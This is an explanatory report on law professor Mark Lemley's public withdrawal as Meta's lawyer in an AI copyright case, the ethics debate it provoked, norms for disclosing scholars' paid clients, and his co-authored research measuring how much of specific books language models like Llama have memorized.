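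Joe Patrice of the legal news site Above the Law argues that nobody is entitled to a particular lawyer, least of all "a multibillion-dollar company in a copyright dispute". He says that choosing clients is a business decision and that big clients also avoid firms with unpopular causes. Ethics Alarms quotes Patrice in order to disagree with him.

Patrice clearly has the better argument about Meta itself. There is little reason to fear that an unpopular client will go without lawyers when it has Cooley and Cleary Gottlieb. The point about endorsement is stronger, because Lemley and his colleagues did treat representation as a kind of association. Lemley told Knibbs he did not want to "be associated with" Meta's policies. Mark McKenna, a Lex Lumina partner and law professor who publicly called the withdrawal "the right call", went further, saying the firm had committed from the start to cases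 it felt good about, in terms of both the law and the client. A firm that says this in public has more or less vouched for every client it keeps. McKenna did add that Meta employed lots of good people.

Carrie LeRoy, a partner at Gibson Dunn & Crutcher whom Lemley had taught 25 years earlier, said he was now teaching her "what moral courage in lawyering looks like" and that she hoped many lawyers would follow. Legal Futures found similar praise in many of the replies to his post.

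### Giving the reasons in public

Michael Frisch, the ethics counsel at Georgetown's law school, told Law.com that Lemley's decision to withdraw did not trouble him, but that seeking publicity or making negative public statements about the client raised "potential ethics concerns". He noted that lawyers had received sanctions for publicly criticizing current or former clients, but did not say that Lemley had broken a rule.

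Leinbach concludes in Lemley's favor. A lawyer's duty of confidentiality continues after the representation ends. It forbids revealing information gained through the representation or using it against the former client, and Leinbach finds that Lemley did neither. The rules do not require a lawyer to avoid all harm to a former client. Model Rule 1.16 requires a departing lawyer to protect the client's interests, but its examples are tasks such as returning papers and refunding unearned fees, so Leinbach takes it to cover the client's interests in the case, not its general reputation. He leaves open whether the rules should be stricter.

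Michael McCabe, who specializes in ethics for intellectual property lawyers, thinks the post breached confidentiality and was disloyal. In comments that Legal Futures collected, he argues that California's duty of confidentiality covers even public information, including the fact that a lawyer represents a client. He also says that Lemley left Meta "midstream" and exposed it to bad publicity that could influence a jury.

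California's duty is strict, and Leinbach, who works only from the Model Rules, does not address it. But it is hard to say what secret Lemley revealed. Lex Lumina had advertised the representation on its own website in 2023, presumably with Meta's consent, and Lemley's stated reasons were his own opinions about policies that Meta had itself announced. One commenter on Ethics Alarms, who writes as a practicing lawyer, raises the subtler problem that when a company's own lawyer mentions "Neo-Nazi madness", readers may suspect he has seen something inside the company that they have not. The original post did little to prevent this because it named no particular policy, though his statement to Law.com two days later did.

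McCabe's worry about the jury deserves more attention than it got, because Lemley had said that AI companies feared unfriendly juries. He can't easily say, then, that publicly connecting his client with Nazis had no bearing on the case. But Meta's policies were already a national controversy, and any future juror who read his post would also learn that an eminent copyright scholar thought Meta was in the right.

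McCabe also accused Lemley of calling his "Jewish client a Nazi". The client was Meta, not Zuckerberg, but Lemley's phrase covered both, so this error only partly weakens the accusation.

Another ethics lawyer, Eric Cooperstein, wrote that he was looking for the rule that allows a lawyer to announce the firing of a client and could not find it. This argument is weak as it stands, because conduct rules mostly list what lawyers must and must not do, and they don't expressly permit a lawyer to announce a new client either. Marcus Hall, also a lawyer, argued more modestly that "noisy withdrawals" are frowned upon whether or not a rule forbids them, and could prejudice the client now or in a later case. He meant withdrawals that the lawyer announces with reasons that reflect badly on the client. In legal ethics, the phrase can also mean that a departing lawyer disowns earlier work because the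 client is using it for fraud, which nobody suggests Lemley did.

Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, made the most careful objection on his blog. He accepts that Lemley may criticize Meta, a public company whose policies had nothing to do with the lawsuit, but he dislikes Lemley using his role as its lawyer to amplify the criticism. Lemley could have withdrawn without comment and kept attacking Zuckerberg as a private citizen, but hardly anyone would have noticed. The story spread because Zuckerberg's "own lawyer" could not stand him. Turley calls this a gray area, without claiming it broke a rule, and says he may be "old school".

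Lemley would probably accept Turley's facts. Lemley wanted the break to have consequences for Meta, and it could only if people knew about it. So they disagree about whether a lawyer may publicly drop a client for that purpose.

Turley's answer is the safer general rule, because clients have to trust their lawyers before either knows what they will disagree about. But Leinbach's is a more convincing description of what the written rules forbid.

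The timing of Lemley's post could matter because a lawyer owes more to a current client than to a former one. He posted on the same day he withdrew. If he posted before the withdrawal took effect, he was attacking a current client and the stricter duty applied. Ethics Alarms cites a related District of Columbia rule against intentionally damaging a client during the professional relationship, but acknowledges that Lemley doesn't practice there.

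### What he still owed Meta

After he stopped representing Meta, Lemley still owed it part of the duty of loyalty, which forbids a lawyer to act against a client's interests. In California, the state Supreme Court's decision in *Oasis West Realty v. Goldman* (2011) largely determines how much of that duty remains after a representation ends.

In 2004 Oasis hired Kenneth Goldman, a lawyer with influence in Beverly Hills politics, to help win city council approval for a luxury hotel and condominiums. His firm earned about $60,000 before he ended the work in 2006. The council approved the project in 2008. Goldman then went door to door with his wife, collecting signatures for a referendum to overturn the approval. They spoke to about ten neighbors and, with some later work by his wife, gathered roughly 20 signatures. The project survived the referendum by 129 votes, and Oasis sued Goldman and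 his firm for more than $4 million.

Goldman relied on a California law that lets judges throw out weak lawsuits aimed at speech on public issues. An appeals court agreed with him, since he had no new client on the other side and had not disclosed any secrets. The state supreme court reversed. It held that, even when acting purely as a citizen, a lawyer may not injure a former client in a matter where the lawyer represented that client, or use knowledge from the representation against the client. Goldman had learned Oasis's strategy and then opposed the same project, so the court thought it reasonable to infer that he had used what he knew.

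The court decided only that the claim had enough merit to continue, and it did not impose "a broad categorical bar" on what lawyers may say. The damages it pointed to were a little over $3,000 in legal fees for a letter telling Goldman to stop. It also discussed a standard treatise's example, in which a tax lawyer may represent a company that wants a particular tax break while campaigning to abolish future tax breaks of that kind, because the campaign does not affect the client's own claim.

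Lemley's position was much better than Goldman's. Goldman tried to undo what Oasis had hired him to obtain. Meta had hired Lemley to defend it against a copyright suit, and when he withdrew he said that it should win. His attack concerned content moderation and diversity programs, on which he is not known to have advised the company, and he drew on public announcements. To apply *Oasis West* to him, Meta would have to argue that the insult itself hurt it in the copyright case, and that argument would rely on McCabe's speculation about jurors.

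His work on copyright since then is a better test of the duty. In the 2026 paper with Cooper, he accepts that a trained model can sometimes count as a copy of the works in it, which does not help Meta. But the paper makes a general argument about the law, much like the tax lawyer's campaign. It would be different if he had used what he learned about Llama as Meta's lawyer or had helped the *Kadrey* plaintiffs, but there is no sign that he did either.

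### Consequences for Lemley and Meta

Nobody has reported any discipline of Lemley or any claim by Meta against him. A complaint or dispute could have stayed private, because the State Bar of California generally keeps complaints confidential unless it files charges, and a company can settle a grievance privately. A public lawsuit over the post would also have drawn new attention to it, so Meta had good reason to drop the matter even if it was angry.

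Lemley's withdrawal had no visible effect on the case, though Techdirt had predicted that losing a lawyer of his standing "could have a real impact on Meta". Cooley had worked on the defense with him since at least September 2023, and Meta won two summary judgment motions within a week in June 2025, one on fair use and the other on a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (Sookman, 2025, *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles*). A jury could still hear the remaining claim about file sharing, but Meta's conduct with BitTorrent is likely to matter far more there than anything Lemley posted.

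## Professors as paid advocates: the dispute from 2016 to 2026

Lemley's readers also had reason to want to know who he worked for. Judges, journalists and other scholars treat his articles as independent scholarship, and some of those articles address questions on which AI companies were paying him to take a side. In 2016, years before the AI suits, he helped write rules for professors who write about questions they are also paid to argue.

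### The 2016 open letter

In *Open Letter on Ethical Norms in Intellectual Property Scholarship*, Feldman, Lemley and colleagues (2016) thought the trend of professors taking clients was mostly healthy, because courts complain that legal scholarship has little to do with the real world and students worry that law school doesn't prepare them for practice. Professors can also bring a more neutral view to debates that interested parties would otherwise dominate. About fifty people signed the letter, including Mark McKenna, later Lemley's colleague at Lex Lumina.

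The letter's drafters worried that companies with a stake in intellectual property policy were giving more to scholars and research centers while universities were cutting their own research funding. Some donors wanted to see or approve papers before publication. The drafters assumed that no academic believes his own judgment is for sale, but they cited medical evidence that this belief offers little protection. A 2003 review in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* combined eight articles covering more than 1,100 studies. According to the letter, industry-sponsored trials were 3.6 times as likely as others to reach conclusions that favored industry. In other research, doctors who took company money for continuing education insisted that it would not affect their practice, then prescribed more of the sponsor's drugs.

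This evidence applies only partly to law. Companies can choose to fund people whose ideas they already like, which would produce a similar pattern without changing anyone's mind. The letter also says that someone paid for holding a position may become locked into it and stop listening to good arguments on the other side. This subtler effect seems more relevant to legal scholars.

The signatories adopted eight norms for their own work. Those on clients and advocacy matter most for Lemley:

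- They disclose prominently, on a faculty web page or somewhere equivalent, every paid consulting or legal job relevant to their research. A general statement that they receive money from various sources is not enough. Payments under $1,000 are exempt.
- If a client's identity is confidential, they disclose that they have such a client as soon as the rules of practice allow, and publish nothing on the subject until then. A footnote reads "subject" broadly. A professor secretly arguing over what counts as a patentable invention should not write about any part of that doctrine that bears on the case, but may write about the rest of patent law.
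- They do not let a funder dictate the conclusions of their research. They may write briefs and white papers for clients, but must make clear in the document that they are writing as advocates.

They also promised to name whoever funded a particular paper, to refuse funders a veto over publication and to share their data where possible. The promises were voluntary. Students edit most American law reviews, which generally did not ask authors about conflicts of interest.

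### What Lemley disclosed about his AI clients

Lemley seems to have been open about whom he worked for and when he was writing as an advocate. His work for both Stability AI and Meta was public by the fall of 2023, before his 2024 article on generative AI and all of his research on memorization. In his filings for the two companies, he wrote openly as a defense lawyer.

Lemley named fewer of his clients than the letter requires. In November 2026 his Stanford Law School faculty profile, *Mark A. Lemley*, listed "generative AI companies" among his past clients without naming Stability or Meta, though it named the biotechnology company Genentech and the motorcycle club Dykes on Bikes. His June 2026 résumé names Facebook, as Meta was then called, among the clients of his previous firm, but lists no clients for his years at Lex Lumina.

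"Generative AI companies" is more informative than "various sources", but readers can't tell from it which lawsuits are relevant. The norm covers agreements that scholars "have made", so the more natural reading is that Lemley should have named both companies, though he could answer that the letter is mainly concerned with continuing relationships and that his had apparently ended by then. Disclosure is the scholar's responsibility under the letter, although in this case readers could easily find the names themselves. A press excerpt on Stanford Law School's own site, *AI's Memorization Crisis*, identifies him as a lawyer who had represented Stability AI and Meta.

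His disclosures vary from paper to paper. In a 2025 study of how much language models memorize, he disclosed that he had represented AI companies in copyright litigation and said that nothing in the paper should be attributed to them, but he did not name them. Three of his co-authors also disclosed ties to industry and named the companies, including the computer scientist Percy Liang, who listed five. The letter only requires a paper to name those who paid for the research, and this one does (a Stanford grant). But the most striking results concern Meta's models, and the paper discusses *Kadrey*, so readers had good reason to want to know that Lemley had been Meta's lawyer in that case.

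A follow-up paper from March 2026 has no disclosure about Lemley's clients, though its acknowledgments mention that another co-author had since joined OpenAI. In his 2026 law review article with Cooper, however, Lemley disclosed that he had no clients as of July.

Fuller disclosure is not hard. James Grimmelmann, a Cornell law professor who signed the 2016 letter, disclosed in his author note to *Talkin Bout AI Generation* (2025) Microsoft's funding of his research lab and of an institute at a law school he had since left.

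### Measuring how much of a book a model has memorized

A model has memorized a passage from its training data if the passage can be extracted from it nearly word for word. Researchers had usually measured memorization as an average over a large dataset. That average is of little use in a copyright case because the court has to decide about a particular book.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured memorization book by book. The paper first appeared in May 2025, four months after Lemley left Meta, and they have since revised it. They tested 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, including several versions of Meta's Llama. The 200 test books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 torrented books that Meta had used for training. The researchers drew 100 at random and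 chose the rest deliberately, including books by the *Kadrey* plaintiffs, bestsellers and some obscure titles.

They gave a model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters to the end of the book, which meant about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%. To reach that threshold, a model has to give each correct token a probability of about 87% on average, which it very rarely does for 50 tokens of text it has not memorized.

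Most models had memorized little of most books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights. By this test, about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and nearly all of *1984* could be extracted from it in pieces, although the average across Books3 was only about 0.6% of passages. The table compares *Harry Potter* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey.

| Model | Book | Share extractable with a probability of at least 1% | Share extractable with a probability of at least 50% |
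|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the *Kadrey* plaintiffs' books had extraction results similar to those for *Sandman Slim*. One exception was *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates. With longer prompts, the researchers could extract most of it from Llama 3.1.

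To check that they were not just measuring how predictable prose is, they ran the same test on Llama with books published after its training. They extracted only copyright notices and popular quotations. They also gave Llama 3.1 the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it continue from its own output. With a little help at the chapter breaks, where the model tended to stop, it produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page *Harry Potter* book.

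### How each side can use the results

The study is mainly useful to authors as evidence that a model can itself be an infringing copy or a derivative work (a new work based on an existing one). Judges had so far not been receptive to that argument. If a court accepted it, each download of Llama could count as distributing a copy of *Harry Potter*. Cooper and colleagues conservatively assume a million downloads. They warn that if open-weight models turn out to have memorized many books, the possible damages and orders to destroy models would be "an existential threat" to the companies. The results also weaken the comparison with Google Books, because the court in that case had dismissed the risk that hackers could access the scanned books.

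AI companies can point to the many books that models barely memorized. They also have a strong argument against class actions, which require copyright owners to share common questions of fact. Whether a model contains someone's book depends on the model and the book, and the answer differed even between books by Coates. An author whose novel is as lightly memorized as *Sandman Slim* would gain little from raising the issue in an individual suit. If a user needs a thousand prompts to get one passage, a court might hold that user partly responsible for the copy.

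Some scholars would give the companies more protection. The law professor behind ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) proposes requiring plaintiffs to prove that a model memorized specific works by showing an infringing output. A calculated probability would probably not be enough under that rule. Lemley told a journalist quoted by Stanford Law School that a model may contain a copy of a book, or only a set of instructions for making one on request.

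Two follow-up papers changed the method, and the changes help different sides. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) also counted continuations that differ from the original by up to five tokens, because they had found that exact matching misses a lot. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model had a 14% chance of producing the exact text but at least a 72% chance of producing something very close, such as the same sentence with different spacing around a dash. Copyright covers near copies too, so counting them helps authors.

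*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), another paper Lemley co-wrote, examines false positives in tests for memorization. A model that can repeat a sentence has not necessarily memorized it. One published method gets Llama 2 to produce a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it works equally well for something a basketball player said in 2026, years after the model was trained. The researchers therefore compare each result with similar text that the model cannot have seen. For ten-token snippets of Wikipedia, about 24% of one model's apparent hits were false, so plaintiffs who rely on short matches risk citing text the model had not memorized.

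The same comparison can detect that a model has memorized a 50-token passage from a book even when the model is so unlikely to produce the passage that nobody could ever extract it by prompting. Such evidence helps authors less if, as Lemley and Cooper expect, courts care only about works that are easy to extract.

### Whether an awkward result shows independence

This research is the best evidence that Lemley's clients did not control his conclusions. It was awkward for Meta, and perhaps more so for Stability, which he was still defending when the first paper appeared. In 2023 he had signed a filing in which Stability said its model contained no copy of any particular training image. The new study showed that a model's weights can encode a whole work, though it concerned text, and image models may behave differently.

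The paper has limits as evidence, partly because Meta was no longer paying Lemley. Cooper conceived the study and ran the experiments, while Lemley and another law professor, Amy Cyphert, led the legal analysis, so each side can cite the division of work. The paper also expressly leaves aside whether training is fair use, the question on which Lemley and his clients agreed. And the letter was about tendencies across many papers, which can have exceptions, just as some company-funded drug trials go against the sponsor.

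The order of events helps him more. He published *Fair Learning* two years before the suits against Stability and Meta, so the companies more likely hired him for his views than changed them. He was not a complete outsider even then, since his firm already worked for Facebook and Google. Since 2021 he has become less worried about AI output that competes with the originals, which suits developers. But he has also accepted that some models may be copies, which he probably would not have done if he were committed to his clients' position.

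### Menell's complaint about copyright scholars

Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, objects mainly to scholars' methods, so better disclosure would not satisfy him. In *On the Devolution of Copyright Scholarship*, the text of a lecture for Columbia's law school, Menell (2025) distinguishes between interpreting the law as it is, arguing for what it should be, and studying how it works in practice. Judges need faithful interpretation, and he argues that scholars who blur it with their own policy preferences, or cite only the authorities that help them, damage the rule of law and academic integrity.

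Menell sees much of the change in amicus briefs. Before 1990, only one law professor had filed one in a Supreme Court copyright case. Since then, law professors have filed more than seventy, with over a thousand signatures, in twenty cases. He also describes a growing gap between how judges read copyright law and how most copyright scholars do.

He is personally involved in the dispute, since he says colleagues have increasingly ostracized him. He also files briefs, consults and testifies as an expert. He says he does this work as a scholar and not as an advocate, but the professors he criticizes would presumably say the same about their own work.

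In his introduction, Menell mentions Lemley only as a co-author of their casebook, the most widely used in intellectual property, but Lemley's career fits the pattern well. His Stanford profile credits him with more than 80 amicus briefs. His résumé shows that in 2016 he wrote one for Facebook, Google and other internet companies, and another for 50 professors supporting Samsung against Apple. A judge could tell from the cover whether a brief was for companies or professors. That distinction was less clear in 2006, when he wrote a single brief for 38 professors together with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group he advises. The 2016 letter does not address this because its rule on advocacy covers work for clients, not briefs that professors file in their own name.

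The same problem arose in *Kadrey*, where law professors filed rival amicus briefs and each group presented its reading of the law to the judge as scholarship. One brief cited *Fair Learning*, in which Lemley and Casey mostly argued for what courts should do. A judge who reads their argument in a brief could mistake it for a description of settled law.

Menell's distinction is sound, but it is hard to apply to a question no court has answered. In 2021 no court had ruled on training generative models, so any account of how fair use applied to such training was partly a proposal. Opposing briefs are also a partial remedy, because each side has a reason to point out where the other's claims go beyond the case law.

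### The case for professors who practice

The memorization study shows what a practicing lawyer can add. Computer scientists already knew that models memorize, but the legal part of the paper is about what a plaintiff has to prove about a specific book, what a judge needs before certifying a class, and why releasing a model differs from keeping it on a company's servers. Lemley had spent decades arguing cases decided on points like these.

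Lemley's salary is also an argument for his independence. He told Knibbs that he had a full-time teaching job, and a lawyer with one can refuse or drop a client more easily than a lawyer who lives on fees. He did drop Meta, at some cost to himself. But a salary mainly protects against open pressure. The doctors in the studies that he and his co-authors cited in 2016 also had other income, and benefits much smaller than a large client's fees still seemed to influence them, so a salary doesn't replace disclosure.

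Lemley also does not always side with technology companies. In 2026 he was lead counsel and a co-author of a brief for copyright scholars supporting the plaintiffs in *Emmerich Publications v. Particle Media*, a Fifth Circuit appeal against the company behind the news app NewsBreak. This is only one brief, and he wrote it as the lawyer for a group of scholars, a double role that Menell distrusts.
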